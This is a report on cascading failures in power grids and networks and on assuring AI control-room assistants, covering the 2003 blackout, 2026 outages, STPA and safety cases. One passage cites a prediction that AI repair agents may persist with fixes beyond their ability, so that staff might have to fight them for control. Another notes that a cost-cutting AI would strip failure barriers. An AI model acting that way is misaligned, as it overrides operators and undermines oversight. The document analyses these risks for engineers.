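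The pair also collapses more suddenly. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of such models, describes a single network as breaking down continuously and an interdependent system as breaking down abruptly. In the example with four links, about 31% of the nodes still work just before the collapse, and then almost none do. An operator therefore can't assume that a system that has coped with several small failures will cope with the next one.

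Buldyrev and colleagues found that having a few highly connected hubs makes a pair of interdependent networks more vulnerable to random failures, even though it helps a single network withstand them. Random failures seldom hit a hub directly, but in an interdependent pair, a hub may depend on a minor node in the other network and fail when that node does.

The model is harsher than reality because it leaves out batteries, staff who can run a station by hand, and partial failures. It supports the claim that two-way dependence is dangerous better than it predicts how many failures a particular grid could survive.

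### Data centres and the grid

AI and the power grid depend on each other. Grid operators use AI for forecasts, and AI runs in data centres, which are among the grid's largest customers. When a short circuit makes the voltage dip, a data centre's backup power system may quickly disconnect the centre from the grid to protect its computers.

*EMT Modeling and Coordinated Mode-Transition Ride-Through Control of Modern Data Centers* (2026) reports that a fault on one 230-kilovolt line in the eastern United States in July 2024 caused about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load to switch to backup power at once. *Comparison of Open-Source PSCAD EMT Models for Large-Scale AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a larger event in Virginia, where 2,970 megawatts of load disconnected. That made voltage and frequency spike, and another 1,099 megawatts then disconnected.

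A sudden loss of customers is dangerous because power stations are still producing electricity for them. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) explains that this can raise frequency and voltage, while a rapid return can lower both. Each data centre may have protected its own equipment correctly, but it is dangerous when many do so in the same second. Grid operators are now proposing or imposing rules that require large computing sites to stay connected through brief disturbances.

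In these events, protective equipment disconnected the load, and data centres also do computing other than AI, so the events don't show AI making bad decisions. Control rooms still depend fairly little on data centres. ERCOT's AI produces forecasts that staff can manage without for a while, and eGridGPT's developers want it to run on the grid operator's own computers. This dependence would grow if operators started relying on cloud-based assistants during emergencies.

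### August 2003: a control room without alarms

The blackout of 14 August 2003 affected an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada and 61,800 megawatts of load, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). It began in Ohio, in the area served by the utility FirstEnergy. The table follows the account in the task force's *August 14th Blackout*.

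| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | The regional coordinator's state estimator, which calculates flows and voltages across the grid, gives a result with too much error. An analyst fixes it but forgets to turn its automatic runs back on |
| 13:31 | A 597-megawatt generating unit near Cleveland trips |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls |
| 14:41 | The server running the alarms fails, and a backup takes over |
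| 14:54 | The backup fails |
| 15:05 to 15:41 | Three high-voltage lines touch trees and trip, one after another |
| About 16:06 | The cascade begins |

The backup server failed because the alarm program was still stalled when it moved there. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08 and saw every expected process running, but the alarms were still frozen. They didn't ask the control room to check the alarms. For more than an hour, nobody in the control room understood that the computers weren't working properly.

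The operators took the silence to mean the grid was fine. When a neighbouring utility, AEP, phoned to say that a shared line had tripped and reconnected, a FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report because his system showed nothing. Most of that system was still collecting correct data and sending it to other organisations. The operators could have found the problem by checking their displays one at a time, but they had no reason to try.

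The three lines tripped because trees had grown too close to them, and none was carrying more than its emergency rating at the time. Each loss then moved load onto the remaining lines, as in the five-line example. EE Power's *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault* (2003) identifies the loss of another line, Sammis–Star, as the trigger for the wider cascade, because it cut off the high-voltage path into northern Ohio from the east.

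Investigators could answer many of the "what if" questions by simulation. They built a model of the eastern grid with more than 43,000 connection points and adjusted it to match measurements at more than 1,500 locations, which took thousands of hours. They then simulated more than 800 possible failures under 15:05 conditions. Before the first of the three lines tripped, none would have broken a limit. After it tripped, two would have overloaded several lines beyond their emergency ratings. Those overloads disappeared when the investigators simulated the grid with the lost generating unit back in service.

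The same investigation provides a check on the interdependent model. The failed servers also ran the program that adjusts the output of FirstEnergy's power plants. In Buldyrev and colleagues' model, that failure would have shut the plants down, but the task force found no sign that losing the program affected the blackout. The computer failure contributed to the blackout by leaving the operators uninformed.

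NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and places responsibility on the people and organisations whose decisions left the alarms unchecked and the trees untrimmed. The same reasoning would apply if an AI assistant had stopped responding that afternoon instead, and an audit that ended with "the AI failed" would not explain why nobody noticed.

### 12 November 2026: a Microsoft gateway

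The Microsoft 365 outage began with a defective software fix that Microsoft installed in July on its gateway servers, which pass traffic between users and services such as email. The defect could make many tasks wait for the same internal resource until the server stopped responding. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that the fix ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft's tests missed the defect because they used different traffic and less powerful machines, and the problem was worse on newer machines.

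Early on 12 November, Microsoft's Teams service switched to the gateway that also handled Exchange Online, the company's email service. The switch was routine, but it added load and changed the pattern of traffic. Nearly 14% of the gateway's servers were already out of service because of an unrelated problem. If the load divides evenly, losing 14% of the servers gives each remaining one 16% more work. Microsoft said it had enough spare capacity for that loss alone.

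About 15 hours after the switch, during the US peak, servers began to hit the defect. Microsoft's traffic system, as designed, sent their work to healthy servers, which then hit the defect too. In less than two hours, more than 80% of servers had stopped responding, which would have left the rest with about five times their normal load. ITPro quotes a Microsoft executive applying the 80% to the company's "fleet", while El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) applies it to servers in North America. Barriers between groups of servers should have contained the failure, but IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that a separate fault disabled them.

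According to Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours*, Microsoft first blamed high load, but said hours later that traffic had not risen and that too many servers were missing. The two problems are easy to confuse because losing servers also increases the load on those that remain.

Recovery was slow because mail systems outside Microsoft kept resending undelivered messages, and repaired servers failed again under the backlog. The main impact lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports cancelled operations and disrupted urgent referrals in Britain's health service. Tools that let OpenAI's and Anthropic's products search users' Microsoft email also returned errors.

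Microsoft said in its preliminary report of 16 November, which was open to revision, that AI had not caused the outage. El Cronista reports that the later post-incident report also ruled out AI tools. Microsoft wrote both reports, and no outside body has published a check of either.

### 13 November 2026: the FAA's network

The next day's failure began at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports testimony by Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA. A technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the agency's telecommunications network, had tried and failed to install a new router there on 21 October. He returned on 13 November, unaware that a fault in the main fibre-optic line was keeping the router from configuring itself properly. He forced the change through, and traffic then flooded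 a backup copper line and spread across the network.

Older equipment received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and became unstable. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports trouble at 17 of the 22 high-altitude control centres. The FAA stopped departures nationwide from about 3:30 p.m. to 8:15 p.m. Eastern time. Nearly 3,500 aircraft were in the air, and controllers landed them safely using the radio and radar that still worked. Reuters' *US could face more serious aviation outages without immediate action, official says* (2026) reports that more than 18,000 flights were eventually cancelled.

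L3Harris and the government disagree about the cause. The company blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blames the vendor, saying the router was sound but badly configured and placed, so messages looped. AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that a senator asked why this installation failed after 68 others had gone without incident. The faulty fibre line may be part of the answer. If so, the earlier installations were weak evidence of safety, because none of them tested the router with a faulty line.

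MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports Duffy's 2 December complaint that L3Harris had not handed over its network logs. The company said FAA officials had been reading them at its headquarters since 14 November. Both accounts could be true if officials could read the logs but not take copies. The dispute concerns ordinary routers, so replacing a black-box model with simpler technology would not have prevented it.

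On 14 November, a day after the failure and before investigators knew the root cause, Bedford said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related". The later accounts from the FAA, Duffy and L3Harris differ in other ways, but all describe a problem with routers and lines, and the FAA has also ruled out its AI scheduling tool, SMART. The finding remains preliminary. On 2 December Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate both the contractor and the FAA's oversight of it.

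### What AI could add

These cases show that cascades can happen without AI. They also provide a way to judge claims about what AI might change, since each proposed danger resembles something conventional equipment has already done.

One danger is that AI could leave operators less time to respond. In 2003, an hour passed between the first of the three line failures and the wider cascade, and operators with working alarms could have used that time to respond. An AI that moved power between lines every few seconds could start a cascade before anyone understood what was happening. Even Microsoft's conventional traffic system spread a defect across most of its gateway in less than two hours.

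AI systems could also respond to the same signal at the same time. Suppose fifteen 100-megawatt bitcoin mines all use the same product to buy electricity when it is cheap. When the price falls, all fifteen start within the same minute and add 1,500 megawatts of load to the grid, as much as it lost in July 2024. Each mine's decision is sensible, so an auditor who examined only one mine would find nothing wrong. This differs from a common-mode failure because no component has failed.

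Wrong information about the grid could also spread. In 2003, the regional coordinator's state estimator modeled a disconnected line as in service. Its calculations didn't match the measurements, so it failed to produce a solution, which at least showed engineers that something was wrong. A machine-learning estimator might give a plausible answer from the same bad data unless its designers added a similar check. Thapa and colleagues describe how other tools could then reuse the wrong information, delaying containment and complicating recovery. Their account is based on a structured reading of the literature, not on a simulation or an observed cascade.

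Hochstein (2026), who writes about software reliability, predicts in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* that some companies will let AI agents deal with software failures before calling a person. He thinks the agents will often succeed, but worries that they will keep trying to fix complex failures that they can't fix. People who join in later would then face the original fault plus the effects of several attempted repairs, and might even have to fight the agents for control. Conventional automation did something similar on a smaller scale when FirstEnergy's servers passed the stalled alarm program to the backup.

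AI might also help stop a cascade. In 2003 the regional coordinator received alarms for FirstEnergy's breakers, but its staff missed them, partly because they had to look up which line each breaker belonged to. An AI that named the lines and connected them with the phone calls might have revealed the pattern by 15:32, when the second line tripped. Much simpler software might have done the same. FirstEnergy didn't even have an alarm to report that its alarms had stopped.

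A warning is useful only if someone can act on it in time. At about 15:33, AEP's conventional software showed that losing the Sammis–Star line would overload another line. AEP asked for a cut in power transfers to relieve that second line, but the cut was so large that nobody had carried it out by the time the line tripped. A better prediction would not have shortened that delay. Here, the argument that AI could limit cascades relies on hindsight, and a live test is difficult because large cascades are rare.

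### Stopping the spread

Engineers have several ways to contain a cascade, and most of them work whether or not AI was involved in the fault.

Early load shedding can stop a cascade with a fairly small cut in demand. In the example of five lines carrying 85 units each, the total load is 425 units, and after one line fails the other four can carry 400. If the operator drops 25 units in time, about 6% of the load, the remaining lines hold. If a second line trips first, the operator has to drop 125 units.

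Operators are reluctant to shed load, or deliberately black out some customers, to prevent a larger blackout that may not happen. When AEP had an overloaded transformer in 2002, it tried everything short of load shedding. The decision is also hard to audit because, if shedding works, the larger blackout never occurs, and only a simulation can suggest whether it would have. Automatic equipment can shed load quickly at a preset limit, which lets people make the hard decision in advance, under less pressure.

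Islanding means splitting a grid into parts that can run separately, so a failure in one doesn't bring down the others. Each part needs enough generation for its own customers, or it must also shed load. Computer networks have an equivalent. The FAA's network stabilised after L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and technicians turned off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans smaller failure zones and separate blocks of gateway capacity.

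Smaller zones cost more to run because they can't share spare capacity. By the formula for the power lines, a pool of 100 servers can run at 99% of capacity and still survive the loss of one. Ten separate zones of ten servers can each run at only 90% to survive the same loss. An AI told to cut costs would treat the barriers between zones as waste. The barriers also need regular tests, since Microsoft's existing ones failed when it needed them.

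Retry limits help keep the backlog from one failure from causing another. If a service that can handle 1,200 requests a second and normally receives 1,000 goes offline for ten minutes, 600,000 requests will be waiting when it returns. If they all arrive in the first minute, the service receives about nine times the load it can handle and fails again. If the senders instead wait a random and increasingly long time between attempts, the spare capacity can clear the backlog in about 50 minutes. Microsoft restored its service gradually and had its email system keep trying to deliver messages for 48 hours instead of 24, so that mail would not be lost during a slow recovery. An AI repair agent needs a similar limit on how often it can try the same fix.

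All of these measures work better with a reserve margin, which is capacity the operator deliberately leaves unused. Operators can easily give this margin away because it seems to do nothing until it is needed. They can make its loss visible by recording, next to every setting the AI chooses, how many failures the system could survive at that setting. In the five-line example, that number would have fallen from one to zero at the step from 80 to 80.5, months before the tree came down.

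## Can an AI system be shown to be safe enough before it is used?

Before the grid operator in the hypothetical storm installs its assistant, someone has to decide whether the assistant is safe enough. The company can work out which mistakes would be dangerous, test for them, and present the evidence in an argument that outsiders can check. That evidence can support a limited claim, for example that one version of the assistant seldom recommends an overload in storms like those in the tests. But testing usually can't show that dangerous failures are as rare as safety standards for protective equipment require, because the tests would take centuries.

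### Finding the dangerous mistakes

Older hazard analysis methods mostly look for parts that could break. But the assistant could black out a town even with every part working, because nobody gave it the relay settings. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looks for ways that people and machines could control a process badly. The *STPA Handbook*, which she and John Thomas published in 2018, divides the analysis into four steps.

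The first step is to list losses and hazards. A loss is anything the people concerned would find unacceptable, and a hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss in the worst conditions. The company might list three losses: injury (L-1), customers without power (L-2) and damaged equipment (L-3). It could then write its hazards like this, with the related losses in brackets:

- H-1: A line carries more current than its relay setting or its rating allows (L-2, L-3).
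- H-2: Customers stay without power when the grid could safely supply them (L-1, L-2).
- H-3: A line is live while a crew is working on it (L-1).

The handbook advises against naming a component or a cause in a hazard. "The AI makes something up" wouldn't qualify as a hazard, because the line would be just as overloaded if an engineer had made the mistake.

Analysts rewrite each hazard as a constraint, such as "no line may carry more current than its relay setting allows". They also write constraints for what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway. Here, someone would have to reduce the load within half a second, before the relay trips. No person can react that fast, so the company learns early that it has to prevent the overload before anyone closes the breaker.

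The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls what and what information each controller receives. The table lists the same details for the assistant.

| Controller | Control actions | Information received |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Updates the assistant and writes its hidden instructions | Customers' error reports |
| Assistant | Recommends switching steps to the operator | Alarms, switching procedures, notes on the grid's layout |
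| Operator | Opens and closes breakers | Alarms, line readings, the assistant's advice |
| Relay | Opens the breaker on the second line | Current on that line |

The relay's setting determines whether the town keeps its power, but the right-hand column doesn't include it. The company can find this gap without knowing how a language model works.

In the third step, analysts consider four ways that each control action could cause a hazard. The controller might fail to give it, give it when it is dangerous, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue it for too long or stop it too soon. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which applies STPA to AI, describes each unsafe control action by its controller, the action, the type of problem, the circumstances and the resulting hazard. The next table uses this format for the assistant's recommendation to close the breaker.

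| Type of problem | Unsafe control action | Resulting requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The assistant doesn't recommend closing the breaker when the town has no power and the second line has room (H-2) | The screen must list every area without power, even if the assistant has no advice about it |
| Given | The assistant recommends closing the breaker when this would take the second line above its relay setting (H-1) | Software must simulate the transfer with the current relay settings and withhold the recommendation if any line exceeds its limit |
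| Wrong time or order | The assistant recommends closing the breaker before a repair crew has left the line (H-3) | Software must withhold the recommendation until the log shows that the crew is clear |
| Lasts too long | The recommendation stays on the screen after another line trips (H-1) | Software must remove the recommendation when the grid's layout changes |

The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe action could happen. The relay database might hold last year's setting, or the query might fail and the assistant might substitute a typical value. A safe recommendation can also lead to an unsafe action if the operator misreads the breaker's name. Each explanation adds requirements, such as blocking all load-transfer advice when the query fails.

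These requirements give an auditor the written standard an investigation needs, and each one traces back to a hazard and a loss. They don't show how often the assistant will break them, because STPA considers the worst case and doesn't estimate probabilities. *RL-STPA* (2026) adds that STPA's steps map clearly onto engineered parts but need reinterpreting for controllers that learned their behaviour. The company can list reasons a language model might ignore a relay setting, but it can't check the design to see which apply.

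The method is also slow and needs experts, as *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) points out. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) therefore proposes using language models to help engineers draft the unsafe actions and their explanations. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to an AI tool of this kind and identified hazards such as an unlogged model call, two outputs attributed to different model versions, and a report emailed with unresolved validation errors. If the company uses such a tool, an auditor may have to examine it as well as the assistant. Nobody can prove that the list of unsafe actions is complete, whether or not a language model helped draft it.

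### How long a failure-free test has to last

Suppose dangerous failures occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of running for T hours without one is e^(−λT). After T hours with no failure, we can ask what rate would have made such a clean run only 5% likely:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3/T

According to the rule of three, if a system runs for T hours without a dangerous failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/T per hour. This figure is an upper bound, so the true rate could be far lower.

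The international standard IEC 61508 covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment carrying out its protective function when needed. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), which limit how often a protective function may fail. The table shows the highest failure rate each level allows for a function in continuous operation, and how long a failure-free test would have to last to show that the function meets that limit.

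| Level | Dangerous failures allowed | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | Fewer than 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 342 years |
| SIL 3 | Fewer than 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,420 years |
| SIL 4 | Fewer than 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,200 years |

The company would not normally seek a SIL for an assistant that only gives advice. But if operators come to rely on it to prevent overloads, it serves a protective function, and the table shows that a few months of good service would be little evidence that it is reliable enough for that role.

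The problem is much older than today's AI. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered aircraft software that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. Fixing faults as they appeared would not shorten the testing enough. For one program, they extrapolated from the faults already found and estimated that the last fault needing removal would take about 340,000 years to appear.

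Some infrastructure has similar targets. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) reports that the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands. For a newer reactor design proposed in Britain, the target was no more than one failure in a billion demands. By the rule of three, a tester would need 30 million failure-free demands for the first target and three billion for the second.

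### More units and earlier evidence

Running many units at once shortens the calendar time. If 342 sites use the assistant for a year without a dangerous failure, they collect the 3 million hours needed for SIL 2. This works only if all the sites run the same version under similar conditions and report every failure. Twenty neighbouring grids in the same storm receive much the same alarms, so their hours provide less evidence than as many hours from twenty different storms. If operators act on the advice during those hours, the public is already exposed to the risk that the test was supposed to rule out.

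Earlier evidence can also reduce the testing needed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, use a Bayesian calculation, which starts from what an observer already has reason to believe and updates it with the test result. An observer who starts with no information and sees 1,000 hours without a failure should expect an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000. In the simplest version of their model, earlier evidence is equivalent to b extra hours of failure-free running, so the limit becomes

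3 / (b + T).

If experience with almost identical equipment justifies a b of 2 million hours, the company needs only one million more hours to reach the SIL 2 limit. But when the test is short, nearly all the confidence comes from b. If the company wants an even chance that the assistant will run for a million hours without failing, and can test it for only 1,000 hours, it must already believe before the test that the assistant has an even chance of running for 999,000 hours without failing.

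A developer's good record provides less support than it may seem to. If a vendor's previous n products all met their target and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini estimate the chance that the next one will too as

(n + 1) / (n + 2).

After eight successes in a row, there is still a one in ten chance that the next product misses its target. This estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and they found no convincing way to measure how similar two software products are. A vendor that moves from ordinary alarm software to a language model has changed almost everything that made its record relevant.

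Some respected practitioners object to calculations like these altogether. As Littlewood and Strigini describe in their 2011 paper, these practitioners think that demanding failure probabilities for design faults wastes money and tempts people to deceive themselves, and they would rather put the effort into better engineering methods. Littlewood and Strigini reply that people can't settle which methods are better without asking how often the resulting systems fail. They also found no agreement on what failure rate developers could claim for software just by following the practices recommended for a given SIL. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, while acknowledging that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

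### Testing the assistant on recorded storms

Because the assistant gives advice in separate situations, the company can count storms instead of hours. Under the rule, n storms without dangerous advice support an upper limit of about 3/n on the proportion of storms in which the assistant gives such advice. To show that this proportion is below one in 1,000, the company needs 3,000 storms without dangerous advice, which would take 150 years of live operation at 20 storms a year. If the assistant gives dangerous advice once during the test, the requirement rises to about 4,700 storms.

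Replaying recorded storms is much quicker, since 3,000 replays at one minute each take about two days. Butler and Finelli found a similar advantage for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. In their example, testing would take over a million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but only 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day. They added that few real-time systems are like this. A control-room adviser comes fairly close.

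Someone still has to decide whether each recommendation was safe. If an engineer needs half an hour for each, checking 3,000 takes 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work. A simulation or a second AI could do the checking instead, but its mistakes could hide mistakes in the recommendations. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, so the main doubt had become whether the test equipment and the checking were correct.

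The company would also have trouble finding 3,000 different storms. Suppose it has recordings of 40 storms and makes 75 variations of each. If all the variations of a storm test the same weakness, the number of independent tests is nearer 40 than 3,000, and the limit rises from one storm in 1,000 to about one in 14.

### Why test results go out of date

A test result applies only to conditions like those in the test. Suppose the assistant has run for 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, and 1% of those hours were in storms. Those 30,000 storm hours support a limit of at most one dangerous failure per 10,000 storm hours. At a site with storms 5% of the time, the same software's overall failure rate could be as high as five per million hours, which is five times the SIL 2 limit. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that software can be much more reliable for one user than for another.

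Conditions can also change at a single site. New solar panels can alter how power flows through a town, or a new data centre can double the evening load. A model may then become less accurate because conditions no longer match its training data, a problem engineers call drift. The rule of three assumes a constant failure rate, so it doesn't account for drift. Butler and Finelli note that if the rate changes over time, a tester has to estimate it separately for each period, which requires even more testing.

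Test results from before an update may not apply after it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, possibly one much worse than the original. The only test evidence that it hasn't is a long run of the repaired version without failure. In conventional software, an engineer can at least see which lines changed. But when a vendor retrains a language model, most of its weights may change slightly, and nobody can list the situations in which its advice will differ.

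If the vendor updates the assistant every month at 100 sites, each version runs for about 73,000 hours in total. Even with no failures, that is only enough to support an upper limit of one failure per 24,000 hours, about four times the highest rate allowed at SIL 1. The vendor could count hours from earlier versions as prior evidence, but only if it first showed that the update had not changed the relevant behaviour. Rerunning the same 3,000 storm replays after each update would help, provided the vendor hasn't adjusted the model until it passes those particular storms.

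Test evidence should therefore have an expiry date and a list of events that invalidate it sooner. For the assistant, these could include a new model version, a change to the hidden instructions, a rebuilt substation, or a season with far more storm hours than the tests covered. The company can detect some kinds of drift by comparing incoming alarms with those in the tests. But it might miss a change, such as a new relay setting, that alters the right response to the alarms while leaving them looking normal.

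### A safety case for the assistant

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The main claim here might be that version 3.1 of the assistant is safe enough to advise a two-person shift on load transfers in one control room. The company then divides that claim into smaller ones that someone can check.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
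|---|---|---|
| The requirements cover the dangerous mistakes | The STPA tables, with comments from operators | A near miss that fits none of the hazards |
| The assistant seldom recommends an overload | 3,000 storm replays without one | Most of the replays come from a few real storms |
| The simulation blocks most overloads that it does recommend | Tests with deliberately bad switching plans | The simulation uses an old map of the grid |
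| Operators reject most of the rest | A drill in which they caught 40 of 50 planted errors | The drill took place on a quiet afternoon |
| The evidence still applies | Records of the version, settings and grid layout | An update, or a rebuilt substation |

The argument explains why these claims together support the main one, and it can fail even if all the evidence is good. Suppose the assistant recommends a plan that would cause an overload in one storm out of 1,000, the simulation misses 10% of such plans, and operators miss 20% of the plans the simulation misses. If these failures are independent, a bad plan goes undetected in one storm out of 50,000. But if the assistant, the simulation and the operator's screen all take relay settings from the same database, a single wrong entry could cause errors in all three, and the rate could be close to one in 1,000. A reader can't find this weakness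 by checking each row separately.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known method for building such a case around machine learning. The method has six stages: defining the scope, setting requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument. If verification shows that the model can't meet a requirement, the developers go back to an earlier stage.

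The second stage turns a safety requirement into something a developer can measure. In an example from the guidance, a car must correctly locate pedestrians at a crossing 50 metres ahead. For the model, this means the box it draws around each person may be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. For the assistant, "do not recommend overloads" could become a limit on the number of overloads it recommends in a fixed set of storm replays, including some with missing or late alarms.

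AMLAS fits some infrastructure AI better than others. It focuses mainly on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples before anyone uses it. A transformer fault detector works this way, and its developer can document the data and the training. A grid operator whose vendor rents a general-purpose language model has no access to that data or the training process, so the third and fourth parts of the operator's case would depend largely on the supplier's claims.

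The method also covers only the machine-learning component. It assumes that the safety requirements for the whole system are correct, and records that assumption. The company would still need something like STPA to produce those requirements, and a wider case to defend them. Hawkins and colleagues also tell developers to consider the people who oversee the model and problems such as automation bias.

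*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case that uses AMLAS for SMIRK, an experimental emergency braking system that detects pedestrians in front of a car. Its developers tested it in a simulator under a deliberately narrow set of conditions. The example comes from vehicles, not an infrastructure operator, but it gives an idea of the work involved. AMLAS calls for 34 pieces of safety evidence, even for one component with one task. The control-room assistant reads free text and could meet a far wider range of situations, so the same depth of evidence would take much more work.

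### When a safety case becomes paperwork

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the independent review, reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. The people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, so preparing the case became a paperwork exercise. When the contractor handed over its work, about 40% of the hazards were still open and another 30% were unclassified.

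A grid operator could make the same mistake with an assistant that has worked well for two years. Two years at one site is about 17,500 hours. By the rule of three, running that long without a dangerous failure is still consistent with a rate of one every eight months. If the managers have already decided to keep the assistant, the people who write its safety case will look for evidence to support that decision. The vendor may write most of the safety case, and the control-room staff may never read it.

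Haddon-Cave recommended that the armed forces keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, have the organisation that runs the equipment write them, and call them "risk cases" so that nobody starts by assuming safety. Replacing safety cases with checklists would not solve the problem, because staff can fill in a checklist just as thoughtlessly. A checklist also makes it harder to see why anyone thought the evidence was enough.

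Another remedy is to have people look for flaws in the argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes standard forms for "argument defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false even if its evidence is genuine. The right-hand column of the assistant's safety case lists a few. The developers of the templates held two workshops on defeaters with staff from Britain's defence ministry and outside experts, and also provide a template for systems that change over time, which would suit an assistant that is updated regularly.

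An auditor can check whether this kind of review has any effect by asking what changed because of it. If the reviewers raised thirty objections and the company neither altered the assistant nor restricted its use, the review may have been a formality. The assistant may also have been good enough to need no changes, so the auditor should read a few of the company's answers to the objections to see whether they contain new evidence or only reassurance.

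### Laboratory tests and working control rooms

Even a carefully written safety case may rely on methods that researchers have tried only in a laboratory. Thapa and colleagues surveyed 226 sources and found a persistent mismatch between AI security research and the conditions in which infrastructure companies work. Researchers typically assume they can repeat an experiment offline, inspect the model and define the limits of the system. But operators can rarely interrupt service for testing, and they often depend on old equipment and on models they can't inspect.

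Researchers often measure the wrong interval. Suppose a study reports that a monitor detects bad advice in two seconds, but the control-room operator then needs another 20 seconds to notice the warning, three minutes to check it and two minutes to get approval for a different plan. Thapa and colleagues recommend measuring the whole period from the start of the unsafe behaviour until someone has contained it. In this example that is more than five minutes, long after a relay that trips in half a second would have acted.

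False alarms also matter more in operation than in a research paper. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of recommendations may look good in a paper, but in a control room that receives 1,000 recommendations a day, it would interrupt the operators ten times a day, and they might soon ignore it. A safety case based on the paper's accuracy figure would leave out this risk.

Thapa and colleagues also describe a gap between principles and procedures. A company might claim in its safety case that it maintains human oversight without telling the night shift who may switch the assistant off, how to return to an earlier version, or which records to save while the grid keeps running. If several companies supply the assistant, it may also be unclear who has to approve an update. An auditor can test the claim of human oversight by asking the night shift to carry out the procedure.

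The survey by Thapa and colleagues doesn't measure how often safeguards fail in practice. They found 157 sources on new AI capabilities for attack and defence, but only 23 on how failures spread from one system to another. A safety case's claims about how failures spread are therefore likely to have the weakest research behind them.

### Deciding with incomplete evidence

The company can narrow the gap with a silent trial, in which the assistant runs on live alarms but nobody in the control room sees its advice. The data are real and the assistant can't mislead anyone. But an assistant that gives dangerous advice in about one storm out of seven could still get through a year with 20 storms without giving any. The trial also can't show how operators would respond to the advice.

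If the evidence still falls short of the target, the company can leave the assistant out, use it with limited confidence or set a less demanding target for its first years. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini argued that a less demanding target should be set openly, as a decision about how much risk society will accept, rather than by claiming more than the technical evidence can prove. Following this advice, the company would tell the regulator that the tests support a limit of one dangerous recommendation in 1,000 storms, and ask whether that is good enough.

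The answer depends partly on what other safeguards there are between the assistant's advice and the breaker. Hawkins and colleagues note that a component without machine learning can take over some of the safety burden. If a simple, well-tested device reliably blocks any switching command that would overload a line, the company has much less to prove about the assistant.

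## What limits can engineers put around an AI system they cannot fully check?

Engineers who cannot show that an AI system will always behave safely can still limit what it can do. In an approach called runtime assurance, they add a small, conventional device that monitors the equipment and takes control before the equipment reaches a dangerous state. They then have to prove that this device works, which is far easier than proving that the AI does. The approach suits a water tank or an aircraft much better than an assistant that gives advice.

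### Checking the protection instead of the model

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student F-16 pilot who passed out during a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. His aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor radioed him three times to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which had been introduced on F-16s less than two years earlier, then detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

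The system needed no information about why the pilot had stopped flying, and it could protect an aircraft flown by a neural network in the same way. The rescue shows that the approach can work outside a laboratory, but a single case doesn't show how often the system fails or takes over when it shouldn't.

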